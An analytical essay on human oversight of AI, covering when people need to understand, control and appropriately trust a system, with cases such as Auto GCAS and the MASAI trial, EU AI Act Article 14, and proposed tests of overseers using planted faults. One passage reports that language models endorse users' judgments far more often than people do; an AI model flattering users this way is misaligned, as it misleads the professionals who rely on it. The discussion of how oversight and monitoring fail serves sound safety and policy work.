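Lee and See found that a system's worst behavior has a disproportionate effect on people's trust, and that first impressions last. If a system starts out unreliable and then improves, people continue to trust it less and use it less. Trust holds up better when a system starts well and then declines, as happened in the heart-sound study.

Distrust can also sustain itself. Suppose a doctor stops using an AI in January after it makes a bad mistake, and the developer fixes the fault in March. The doctor has no reason to try the AI again, so never sees that it has improved.

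A fault's predictability can matter as much as its size. In the experiments that Lee and See reviewed, a small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large, constant one, and people kept relying on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand, since they could work around it. After a mistake, then, the most useful thing a developer can tell people is when it will happen again. If the developer has fixed the fault, evidence from new cases would give people a reason to rely on the system again.

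Restoring trust is a bad goal if the AI hasn't changed. Surface features such as cool colors and photographs can make people trust a website without making the site any better, and a well-worded apology from a chatbot might do the same. Lee and See advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust". They add that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes be better because people can learn when to trust it.

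None of this helps when people don't notice the mistakes. Feedback on outcomes would help, but in many jobs it arrives late or never. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* also reports that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed than individual doctors to detect a malfunction. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose doctors are right 80% of the time, independently of the AI. If the AI is right 90% of the time, a doctor will disagree with it in about 26% of cases. If the AI's accuracy drops to 60%, the doctor will disagree with it in about 44%. Few doctors would notice two extra disagreements in ten cases, but a hospital that recorded both answers for 1,000 patients would see disagreements rise from about 260 to 440.

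## Whether the three conditions are necessary, and where they conflict

When a hospital detects a failing AI from the records of 1,000 patients, it does a job that the National Academies committee gave to the people working with the AI. This raises the question of whether those people must understand the AI, control it in time and trust it appropriately for the team to succeed.

The committee didn't set out its claim as a step-by-step argument, but its reasoning seems to be roughly this:

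1. A team does better than both of its members only if it follows the right one when they disagree.
2. The person at work has to decide which one to follow.
3. To decide well, that person has to anticipate where the AI will fail, have time to step in, and trust the AI more in the cases where it is right.

If all of this is true, a team that lacks comprehension, timely control or calibrated trust won't do better than both of its members.

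The claim about disagreements is nearly right, but a team can also gain by pooling two probability estimates or dividing up the work, without anyone choosing whose answer to use.

The claim about what it takes to decide well is partly true by definition, because someone whose trust matches the AI's reliability in each case, and who acts on that trust, is already choosing well. Comprehension is a more substantial requirement, but people can sometimes decide well with very little of it. A doctor who has treated a patient for years might be right to overrule an AI while knowing only its average accuracy, because the doctor's own evidence is much better.

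That leaves the claim that the person at work has to decide, which is the easiest to attack.

### Gains that don't depend on the person at work

Statistical pooling is the simplest counterexample, because software can combine a person's answer with an AI's without the person seeing the AI's.

In many breast cancer screening programs, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the Swedish MASAI trial, an AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists detect cancers.

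Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results for 105,934 women, half of whom had standard double reading without AI:

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
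| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers are those that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of the last one. The 12% drop in AusDoc's headline could easily be chance, because the results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial was meant to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did. The improvement in the share of cancers caught is better established. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

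In the MASAI trial, a fixed rule determined which mammograms got a second reader, so radiologists didn't have to decide. The trial is only a partial counterexample, though, because a radiologist still read every mammogram and had to judge what the AI flagged. It also had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it shows augmentation but can't show synergy, which would require the combination to outperform the AI alone as well.

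The clearest counterexample comes from fighter aircraft. Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged plane into the ground because they have lost their bearings, or because a tight turn has made them lose consciousness. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives these crashes as the cause of 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Auto GCAS, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, is the US Air Force system that takes over from the pilot to prevent them. Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, describe how it works:

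1. It locates the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain.
2. It projects the aircraft's path over the map.
3. It compares that path with the height of the ground nearby.
4. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up hard, at five times the force of gravity.
5. It returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed.

In one case, a student pilot lost consciousness during a high-speed maneuver over Arizona. The aircraft's ground collision avoidance system leveled the wings and began a climb, and the pilot came round in time to help with the recovery. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (NEWSru.co.il, 2026) reports that the head of the company's Israeli branch gave the same count when announcing that Israel's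 F-16s will get the system.

An unconscious pilot can't understand, control or trust the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS). The pilot and the system together still did better than the pilot would have done alone, and the system can't fly a training mission by itself. Auto GCAS is closer to conventional automation than to a language model, but the example is relevant because the committee drew its conditions largely from research on automation.

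The older approach of warning pilots and letting them act fits the committee's conditions much better, but it didn't work well in fighters. Niedober and colleagues cite a 2005–06 Defense Department analysis that found the rate of these crashes had not changed despite numerous ground warning systems. Pilots switched the systems off because of false alarms, and a disoriented pilot may not recognize a warning or respond to it correctly.

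Pilots would also have very little time to respond to a warning. In test flights, pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The engineers concluded that pilots would accept an automatic recovery if it started no more than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. A warning given that late would leave the pilot 1.5 seconds to respond, and drivers take an average of 2.25 seconds in urgent takeovers. An earlier warning would allow more time, but it would often be a nuisance because pilots would already be planning to pull up.

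### Whether the conditions have only moved

A defender of the committee could reply that in each of these cases the designers met the conditions beforehand.

The history of Auto GCAS supports this. Its designers had to anticipate what the aircraft would do in a recovery and how wrong the map and sensors might be. They decided in advance when the system would step in. Trust came from years of testing. Engineers told Niedober and colleagues that they began with "healthy skepticism" and became less skeptical as the system kept working. Pilots initially disliked the idea of a system taking full control, according to Air University. But 65% of the test pilots and 80% of the engineers surveyed came to prefer a system that acts and then informs the pilot.

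Each condition was also still partly met for the pilots. For *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) interviewed 15 test pilots about what made them trust the system. The most important factor was that it avoided false alarms. The pilots also valued two arrows on the display that move toward each other as the system gets closer to stepping in, which let a conscious pilot anticipate the intervention. Pilots can also override the system or switch it off.

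The same reply works for the other counterexamples. Somebody had to establish that mammograms with high scores were riskier and decide what score would call for a second reading. Anyone who pools the two parties' answers has to know something about how their errors are related.

The reply is factually correct, but it changes the committee's claim, which was about the people in the team. If it's enough that somebody understood the system at some point, the claim is almost impossible to refute, because any machine that works well probably had a designer who understood something about it. To be useful, the claim must specify who needs to understand what, and when.

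Having designers meet the conditions instead of pilots works for Auto GCAS because the problem is unusually simple. Flying into the ground is always bad, the terrain is known in advance, and the same maneuver is nearly always a good response. A doctor deciding whether to believe an AI about a patient has none of these advantages. The patient might mention a symptom that isn't in any record and that no designer could have planned for.

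So the person doing the work needs the three conditions to the extent that the right decision depends on information only they have at the time. This claim is weaker than the committee's, but the counterexamples don't refute it, and it still applies to much of medicine, management and military work.

### Handling AI like a working dog

A different objection is that modern AI may be too opaque for even its designers to understand, in which case requiring comprehension would rule out almost every team. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, responds that soldiers have long worked with opaque partners. Nobody can see how a combat dog reaches its decisions, but its handler knows when it is likely to misbehave. Wood proposes that people who work with opaque AI in war and medicine should think of themselves as handlers too.

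On this view, trust depends more on familiarity than on transparency. Pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows more about why animals behave as they do. Handlers of an AI should therefore be involved from the start, taking part in its training, learning what data it was trained on, watching it make mistakes and trying to trick or break it. They would decide in the field whether it was safe to use, and have a say in its retraining if something went wrong.

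Wood argues that people don't need to know how the system works inside, but still expects handlers to predict reliably which situations will lead the AI into mistakes. That ability is comprehension as defined here, so the disagreement is only over how people acquire it.

Familiarity is probably not enough. Wood concedes in a footnote that owners aren't always good at predicting their pets' behavior, and that prediction also takes some technical knowledge. If familiarity increases trust faster than it improves prediction, handlers will trust the AI too much. Wood's argument is philosophical and not based on an experiment, and the evidence from other studies is mixed. The workers who played Bansal and colleagues' game learned a simple error boundary through practice but struggled when the errors followed no clear pattern. Physicians barely noticed when the heart-sound AI got worse. Handlers,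 though, would have much longer to learn and would be deliberately looking for failures.

Wood also discusses several ways in which AI systems differ from dogs:

- Dogs make mistakes out of fear or frenzy, while an AI may fail because of bad training data or an enemy's interference. Handlers would have to learn a different set of warning signs.
- One AI may run on many networked machines, so a single fault can spread to all of them.
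- People can become too attached to machines that are meant to be expendable. One soldier ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot.

For the last problem, Wood suggests pairing handlers with a program that can be loaded into different machines, so that losing a machine doesn't mean losing the partner. But an update can change an AI's behavior overnight, leaving the handler with instincts learned from the old version.

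Wood also points out that we can't say which of two AIs deserves more trust without specifying what we are trusting them to do. One AI might find and hit enemy vehicles very reliably without considering whether civilians are nearby, while another might hit fewer because it holds back when civilians could die. A soldier could have perfectly calibrated trust in the first AI's aim and still be wrong to use it.

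### What safety requires

The conditions may matter more for safety than for average performance. Auto GCAS shows that safety doesn't always require the operator to meet them, but two well-known accidents show what can happen when a system depends on the operator.

The first is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, which *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut them off. More than a third of the core melted. A local journalist later said that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left the pumps alone. They were able to override an automatic safety system, but they misjudged the water level because the control room had no direct indicator of it and the reading they relied on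 instead was misleading.

The second is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up, which made the wings stall, or lose lift. The remedy is to push the nose down, and the crew had more than four minutes, but they never worked out what was happening. The stall warning made this harder because it went silent when the nose was so high that the computer treated the readings as invalid, and started again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose.

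The pilots had control of the plane and enough time to save it. Elish argues that the operators at Three Mile Island lacked both the information and the authority to correct the problem. Both crews lacked comprehension, and at Three Mile Island, being able to override the system without understanding it was worse than having no override. If the design relies on a person to prevent the harm, that person needs all three conditions. If it doesn't, giving them an override may add a new way for things to go wrong.

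### Who takes the blame

Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the way the nearest operator takes the blame and so protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver. After Three Mile Island, the press blamed human error, although managers had ignored a recurring fault in the plant's filters. US aviation rules still make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the computer does. Elish says that responsibility hasn't spread along with control, which is now distributed across designers, managers and machines.

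This doesn't happen after every accident. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. A software error made the machine appear to have delivered no radiation, so the technician repeated the dose. Blame fell on the manufacturer. Elish suggests this was partly because the technicians had no way of knowing about the fault, and partly because the facts emerged slowly, after investigators had traced the cause.

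Elish's most recent example, the Uber crash in Tempe, is less clear. A few days after the crash, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and didn't rule out charges against the operator. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020 (DW, *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash*, 2020). The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023).

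Elish wrote when only the NTSB's preliminary findings were available. The full investigation found fault with both the operator and Uber, and neither one's fault excuses the other's.

People can be blamed for a system they don't understand or control, but the three conditions are necessary for that blame to be fair. If the conditions have moved to the designers, who understand the system and decide when it will act, then the designers should also answer for what it does. For example, if Auto GCAS failed because of an error in the terrain map, it would be unfair to blame the unconscious pilot.

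The same concern applies to Wood's proposal, under which handlers are responsible for what their AI does. That is reasonable if handlers can test the AI, refuse to use it and influence its retraining. If an army gave them the title and the responsibility without those powers, it would create a moral crumple zone.

In November 2026, AI leaders publicly argued over whether people should ever hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, according to Axios's *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026).

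### Where the conditions conflict

Even when a person needs all three conditions, improving one can damage another. The best-known conflict is what Endsley calls the automation conundrum in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017). As a system becomes more autonomous and reliable, its operators know less about what is going on and are less likely to be able to take over when they need to.

Whether this makes the team less safe depends on how much the system improves. Here are some invented figures for a car that a person supervises:

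| System | Failures per million trips | Share the person catches | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| Somewhat more reliable | 60 | 50% | 30 |
| Much more reliable | 10 | 20% | 8 |

The modest improvement causes more accidents, because people relax more than the system's reliability justifies. The large improvement prevents accidents even though people catch very little, and would do so even if they caught nothing. The conundrum is therefore a reason to worry about systems that are reliable enough for people to stop watching but still need to be watched, rather than an argument against reliable systems.

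Better calibrated trust doesn't ensure that a person can step in when a system fails, and it may even make this harder. If the system fails once in 100,000 trips, someone who trusts it exactly as much as it deserves has good reason to expect no failure today. Looking away is then a fairly natural response, and it leaves the person unable to step in.

Comprehension can also conflict with timely control, because explanations take time to read. Suppose a radiologist has 60 seconds for each X-ray and needs 40 of them to examine it properly. An explanation that takes 30 seconds to read leaves only 30 for the X-ray. The explanation is worth reading only if it helps more than the lost 10 seconds of examination would have. The problem is worse in combat, where Wood notes that soldiers may have little time to double-check their data or an explanation. Handlers do most of their learning before they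 need it, which is one of the better arguments for the handler approach.

The arrows in the fighter's display avoid most of this conflict because pilots learn what they mean in advance and can read them at a glance. But Lyons and colleagues warn that the arrows also show pilots how close they can get to the ground. Pilots who believe that the system will always save them might fly more aggressively. The system's designers assumed that pilots would fly as they did before, and aimed to prevent up to 98% of the crashes in past records. Better comprehension of when the system will step in could therefore encourage pilots to take more risks.

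There is also a tension between protecting people and keeping their trust. The designers of Auto GCAS ranked their principles in this order:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not impede the pilot.
3. Avoid collisions.

The collision avoidance system puts avoiding collisions last because pilots can switch it off, and they would probably keep it off much of the time if it kept interrupting them. Pulling up earlier would leave a bigger margin for errors in the map, but the designers gave up some of that margin so that pilots would leave the system on.

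### Why meeting all three is not enough

The three conditions help a team use complementary abilities, but they don't create those abilities. Suppose a doctor understands an AI perfectly, has plenty of time and trusts it to the right degree, but is wrong whenever the AI is wrong. The team can't do better than the AI alone, because the doctor can't correct any of its errors.

A team can also fail for more ordinary reasons. *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) tested a stethoscope that records 15 seconds of heart sounds and electrical activity. Three algorithms then give a yes-or-no result for a form of heart failure, an irregular heart rhythm and heart valve disease. The researchers randomly assigned 205 British primary care practices either to receive the stethoscopes and training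 or to carry on as usual.

After 12 months, the practices with AI stethoscopes were no better at detecting heart failure. Their detection rate was 0.94 times that of the other practices, with a confidence interval of 0.86 to 1.02.

The main reason seems to be that doctors hardly used the device. The 972 users recorded 12,725 examinations, about 13 each over the year. The practices had 701,933 registered patients, so at most 1.8% of them had an examination with it. If those patients had an average risk of heart failure and the device doubled their rate of diagnosis, the total number of diagnoses would have risen by less than 2%.

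Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* reports that use of the device declined in some practices because it added extra steps and didn't work well with electronic health records. Patients examined with it were nearly twice as likely to be newly diagnosed with heart failure as those who weren't. But doctors chose whom to examine and presumably picked patients they were already worried about, so the device may explain only part of the difference.

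The trial didn't measure whether doctors understood or trusted the stethoscope, and some may have left it unused because they didn't trust it. But the researchers' explanation doesn't involve trust. The device gave simple answers, doctors were free to ignore them, and nobody had to react within seconds. A few extra steps per patient can be enough to stop a busy doctor from using it.

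## Writing the conditions into designs, laws and tests

A doctor, pilot or operator needs to understand an AI, control it and trust it appropriately wherever the right decision depends on something only they know at the time. The system's designer has to work out which parts of the job those are. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, who criticized levels of automation in 2011, later developed a method for this. *Coactive Design* (2014) starts with how a person and a machine depend on each other, rather than with how much the machine can do alone.

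Some dependencies are hard: the work can't go ahead without help. A robot that can lift only 50 pounds, for example, needs help to lift a 60-pound crate. Others are soft, where help is optional but makes the work faster or more reliable, as when a colleague warns you that it has started to rain. Johnson and colleagues think great teams often differ from good ones in how well they handle soft dependencies.

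### From a list of tasks to a list of requirements

The method goes like this:

1. Break the job into small tasks, and list the knowledge, skills and senses that each one takes.
2. For each task, name one party as the performer and the others as supporters. Then swap the roles, because there is often more than one way to do the task.
3. Rate how well each performer could do the task and how much each supporter could help.
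4. Look for places where one party is weak and another can help.
5. Decide which of these dependencies to support, and work out what each party must be able to observe, predict and direct.
6. Build something that provides this, and check whether it has changed any other dependencies.

The ratings use four colors:

| Color | Performer | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do the task | Could make it more efficient |
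| Yellow | Can do it, but not with full reliability | Could make it more reliable |
| Orange | Can do some of it, but not enough | Has to help |
| Red | Can't do it | Can't help |

A party is observable if the others can see the relevant parts of its status and knowledge of the task. It is predictable if they can plan around what it will do, and directable if they can influence its behavior with commands, suggestions or warnings.

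As an invented example, suppose a drone and its operator are searching the hills for a missing hiker. With the drone as performer and the operator as supporter, the table might look like this:

| Task | Drone | Operator | What the design needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay level in gusts | Green | Red: the radio link is too slow | A drone that does this reliably by itself |
| Choose where to search | Orange: doesn't know where the hiker was going | Orange: has to supply the hiker's plans | A map that shows the drone's next leg and lets the operator redraw it |
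| Fly the route | Green | Green: may know a quicker way round a ridge | The same map |
| Spot a person in the heat image | Yellow: mistakes sheep and warm rocks for people | Yellow: can check the picture | A picture of each find, a known rule for when the drone will ask, and a yes-or-no reply |

For the last task, the operator has to see the picture (observability), know that the drone will hover and ask before it moves on (predictability), and be able to change what it does next by answering (directability).

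The hovering, however, uses up battery time. If the drone hovers for 30 seconds over each of 20 warm rocks, that takes 10 minutes of a 25-minute battery life. The designers could let it fly on and save the pictures for later, but then it would need a way to return to a place it has left. To catch problems like this, the method includes a check on what each new feature changes.

Observability and predictability correspond roughly to comprehension, and directability to control. The table has no column for trust, though a yellow rating shows the operator which of the drone's outputs to double-check. It also has no column for time, so designers would need to add a time budget to each row. If the drone waits 30 seconds for an answer but the operator needs 40 to judge a picture, the operator can't really direct it.

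### How the method did in a robot competition

DARPA, the US military's research agency, set up its Robotics Challenge to encourage the development of robots that could help after disasters. In the first phase, in 2013, each of the 26 teams that qualified controlled a simulated humanoid robot over a connection with a delay of at least half a second. The robot had to walk through mud and debris, attach a hose and open a valve, and drive a car along a road with obstacles.

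A team from the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, including Johnson and colleagues, used Coactive Design and won a robotics competition with 52 of 60 points, ahead of a runner-up with 39. Its robot still fell 12 times, and the designers attribute the win to recovering from problems rather than avoiding them.

The team had tried to automate picking up the hose by recording a successful attempt and playing it back. This kept failing, partly because the robot couldn't tell whether it had a proper grip. The team then let the operator step through the recording and see each movement in advance, which helped the operator spot problems but not fix them. The method worked well once the operator could also change, repeat or skip a movement. In the competition's five hose runs, the team used 50 of these scripts. Half ran without intervention, and eight failed, but the team recovered from every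 failure.

The team also used the ratings to decide how to spend its nine months of preparation. The operator could easily recognize the hose, so the engineers didn't teach the robot to do it. Because of the delay, the operator could do little to help the robot balance, so the engineers put a lot of work into making it walk reliably.

This is good evidence that the method is usable, but weaker evidence that it caused the win. Only one team used it, and that team may have had better engineers. Johnson and colleagues accept that a creative designer could have come up with the same tools without the method. Nobody scored the robot working alone, so the result doesn't establish synergy. The nearest thing to a comparison is the failed attempt to automate the grasp.

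### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act turns similar requirements into legal duties. Its Article 14 covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. Most of the duties fall on providers, the companies that develop the systems. Deployers, the organizations that use them, carry out some of the measures. The table paraphrases each clause of the European Commission's *Article 14* and matches it to a condition:

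| Clause | Duty | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 14(1) | Design the system and its interface so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use | All three |
| 14(2) | Aim oversight at reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse | None (sets the purpose) |
| 14(3) | Match the measures to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, and either build them in or specify them for the deployer | None (sets who does what) |
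| 14(4)(a) | Enable overseers to understand what the system can and can't do, and to monitor it for anomalies | Comprehension, and the noticing part of timely control |
| 14(4)(b) | Enable them to stay aware that they may rely on it too much | Calibrated trust |
| 14(4)(c) | Enable them to interpret its output correctly | Comprehension |
| 14(4)(d) | Enable them to ignore, override or reverse its output, or not use it at all | Control |
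| 14(4)(e) | Enable them to intervene, or to stop the system so that it halts safely | Control |
| 14(5) | For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or bodies, have two competent people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it | Calibrated trust, through a second check |

The law therefore covers all three conditions, but not equally well, because the clauses on control set no time limit. Uber's operator in Tempe could have disengaged the software in at least five ways, so someone reading clause 14(4)(e) on its own might have judged the requirement met. The general duty to make oversight effective could fill this gap, but only if regulators interpret "effective" to include "timely".

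Clause 14(4)(b) of the law addresses only the risk of relying on an AI too much, although in the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues examined, people lost more by ignoring good advice. The clause also requires only awareness of that risk, which has the same weakness as a general warning.

The two-person rule doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Even where the rule applies, two people looking at the same blurred photograph may make the same mistake.

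Other accounts of oversight include conditions that are easy to miss in a list of features. In a chapter described by Universiteit Leiden (2026), Melanie Fink sorts Article 14's requirements into the overseer's authority, comprehension and environment, and warns that adding a person doesn't automatically make decisions safer or fairer. A daily quota of 500 cases, for example, is part of the environment and could prevent effective oversight even if the interface is good. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), as summarized in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), says an overseer needs the power to influence the system, access to the relevant knowledge, enough self-control to act independently and stay attentive, and fitting intentions. A reviewer whose bonus depends on approving cases quickly might meet the first three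 conditions but lack fitting intentions.

Article 14 doesn't apply to anyone yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. One reason was that the technical standards meant to help companies comply were late. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service, gives the new dates in plain terms:

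- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into products, such as lifts or toys

Many systems will remain exempt for longer. The rules will cover a hiring system put on the market before December 2027 only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. The AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery, although the European Commission can add AI requirements under the separate machinery rules. The same reform also weakened a duty relevant to comprehension, so companies now have to take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

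### Whether people can do what the rules ask

The main objection to laws like this is that they assume abilities people don't have. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 policy documents, mostly laws, official guidance and material on risk scores used in US courts and child welfare. Of these, 20 restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 stressed human discretion and 7 called for "meaningful" human involvement. An agency can get round a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone click "approve", so the calls for meaningful involvement are the most demanding. They have three parts in common, which are close to the three conditions:

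- People must be able to overrule the algorithm. Green replies that judges already can, and often use this power to detain defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing.
- They must understand how it works. But explanations can make people trust wrong answers more, and transparency can make errors harder to spot.
- They must not depend on it. But automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check.

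Green also objects that ineffective oversight can be worse than none, because it makes a bad system look safe and shifts the blame to the people using it. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false face recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. The same chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have checked more carefully, but they hadn't chosen the system.

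Courts can make the same mistake. Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as the score didn't determine the sentence. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that if the score can't change any sentence, there is no reason to use it.

Green also cites some positive evidence, from a study in which child welfare workers overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Most of the research concerns one person judging one prediction, but oversight can involve more than that. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes at least three layers of oversight. A radiologist might correct an AI's report on one patient, a developer might notice that the AI's accuracy is drifting across thousands of patients, and a compliance officer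 might order the hospital to have it retrained.

Gaube and colleagues also separate three goals of oversight that differ in difficulty: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and achieving synergy. Article 14 aims to reduce risk, so a team could comply with it and still score below the AI alone on average. The law is therefore easier to satisfy than the National Academies committee's claim. But Gaube and colleagues accept that effective oversight is sometimes infeasible, particularly in real time when many AI agents interact.

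Green doesn't propose removing people either. Government agencies would first have to justify using the algorithm at all, and then show by experiment that people can oversee it. The agencies would test oversight with members of the public in a laboratory, then with the professionals who will use the algorithm, and keep monitoring after adoption. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the agencies, and a regulator could demand much the same evidence under Article 14's requirement that oversight be effective.

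Testing can't settle the part of the criticism that concerns whether a system should be used at all. If it is unjust for a city to track its residents with face recognition, it remains unjust when officers check every match perfectly. Good oversight might even make the practice harder to oppose.

### Colleagues, developers and the people affected

Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, makes a different criticism, which is that Article 14 concentrates on the link between an AI and the person assigned to watch it. On this view, professionals don't carry their expertise around like a tool. They build and maintain it by working with others, so the quality of oversight depends on relationships among people:

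- Professionals learn from each other. An AI that sounds certain may discourage them from asking a colleague, and one that flatters them may make them less willing to hear criticism. Banks cites a study in which leading language models endorsed users' judgments 49% more often than people did.
- Professionals and developers need each other too. Developers should study how a workplace actually operates, and professionals can help choose the data and monitor the models.
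- Professionals also have relationships with the people their decisions affect.

This fits some of the systems already described. Pilots' objections to false alarms shaped the fighter jets' collision avoidance system, and a hospital that pools its doctors' records can detect a malfunction that no single doctor would notice.

However, Banks mostly predicts AI's likely effects on these relationships, and doesn't measure whether professionals who talk more catch more errors. Involving more people also carries a risk. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two overseers, they found that neither might be clearly accountable. Article 14 leaves room for measures such as a required second opinion, since providers can specify steps for deployers to take. A deployer can test whether such a measure works, as long as it tests the group and not just one person.

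### Three tests with pass marks

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two basic ways to check whether oversight works. An auditor can use a checklist, with items such as whether there is a stop button and whether the overseer has had training. Or researchers can watch overseers at work and measure whether they detect errors, intervene and correct them. Checklists take few resources, but a system that nobody is able to oversee can still pass one.

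*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists ways to verify each requirement, such as assessing whether operators can supervise the system and intervene when necessary. To turn that into a test, someone has to decide how often operators must succeed and how quickly. The pass marks below are invented, and real ones would depend on how much harm an error does.

| Condition | Task | What to beat | Example of a pass mark |
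|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Forecast the AI's next action | Someone who knows only how common each action is | Half that person's forecasting error |
| Timely control | Catch a planted fault | The time until harm | At least 95% of overseers make the system safe in time |
| Calibrated trust | Sort right advice from wrong | Always accepting or always rejecting it | Clearly less harm than either |

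**Forecasting the next action.** Testers pause an AI agent at 100 points in its work and ask the overseer how likely it is that the next action will be irreversible. They score each answer by the squared difference between the stated probability and what happens, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Suppose 10 of the 100 actions turn out to be irreversible. Someone who knows only this and always says 10% has an average error of:

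0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09

The pass mark would then be 0.045. An overseer who said 40% before each irreversible action and 10% before the others would just pass. Counting correct guesses would be a poor way to score overseers, since one who always said "no" would get 90 out of 100.

Testers should also ask whether the next action will be a mistake, include some unfamiliar cases, and repeat the test after a major update.

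To test whether an overseer can catch a dangerous fault, the tester lets them work normally for a realistic length of time and then introduces a harmless imitation of one, much as Anthropic did with its planted commands. The tester measures the time from the first visible sign of the fault until the system is safe, rather than until the overseer presses the button.

The pass mark should be the share of overseers who succeed, not their average time. To be 95% confident that at least 95% of overseers would succeed, a company would have to test 59 randomly chosen people with no failures. If one person failed, it would need to test 93 in total, with no further failures. Testing the same few people repeatedly is cheaper, but they will soon expect a fault. Testers also have to count unnecessary stops, because someone who halted the system every minute would otherwise pass.

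If too many people fail, Gaube and colleagues offer a useful way to look for the cause. The information may have been unavailable, or people may have missed or misinterpreted it. If they understood the problem but didn't act, they may have lacked the authority, the skill or a workable way to intervene.

**Sorting right advice from wrong.** Suppose an AI gives 100 pieces of advice, 80 of them right, and that accepting a wrong piece causes 5 units of harm while rejecting a right one causes 1. Accepting everything causes 100 units and rejecting everything causes 80. Someone who accepts 80 pieces at random can expect to cause 96, so they would do better to ignore the AI. The person in the earlier example who had some idea of when the AI was wrong accepted 72 right answers and 8 wrong ones, which causes 48. A test that allowed at most 50 units of harm would pass that person and fail the one who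 accepted advice at random.

Testers can have people answer both before and after they see the advice, as in the studies of reliance. They can also let the AI get worse partway through and see whether people adjust.

The share of wrong advice to include in a test is hard to choose. If an AI makes one error per 100 pieces of advice at work but 20 per 100 in the test, people may become suspicious and do better than they normally would. Deployers can avoid this by occasionally inserting wrong advice into ordinary work, with a safeguard that prevents anyone from acting on it. This would also identify reviewers who know how to spot errors but have no incentive to look.

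### Scores for each party alone

An overseer could pass all three tests in a team that isn't worth having. Testers therefore also need to know how the person and the AI each do without the other. Here is an invented example with 1,000 cases:

| | Errors | Dangerous errors |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 200 | 12 |
| AI alone | 100 | 10 |
| Team | 110 | 3 |

A company that measured only the person and the team could truthfully advertise that its AI cuts errors by 45%, but it wouldn't discover that the AI alone makes even fewer. If it measured only the AI and the team, it would see that the overseer adds errors overall but prevents most of the dangerous ones, and it wouldn't know how much the AI improves on the person. Measuring all three shows that there is augmentation but no synergy, and that the team is the safest option.

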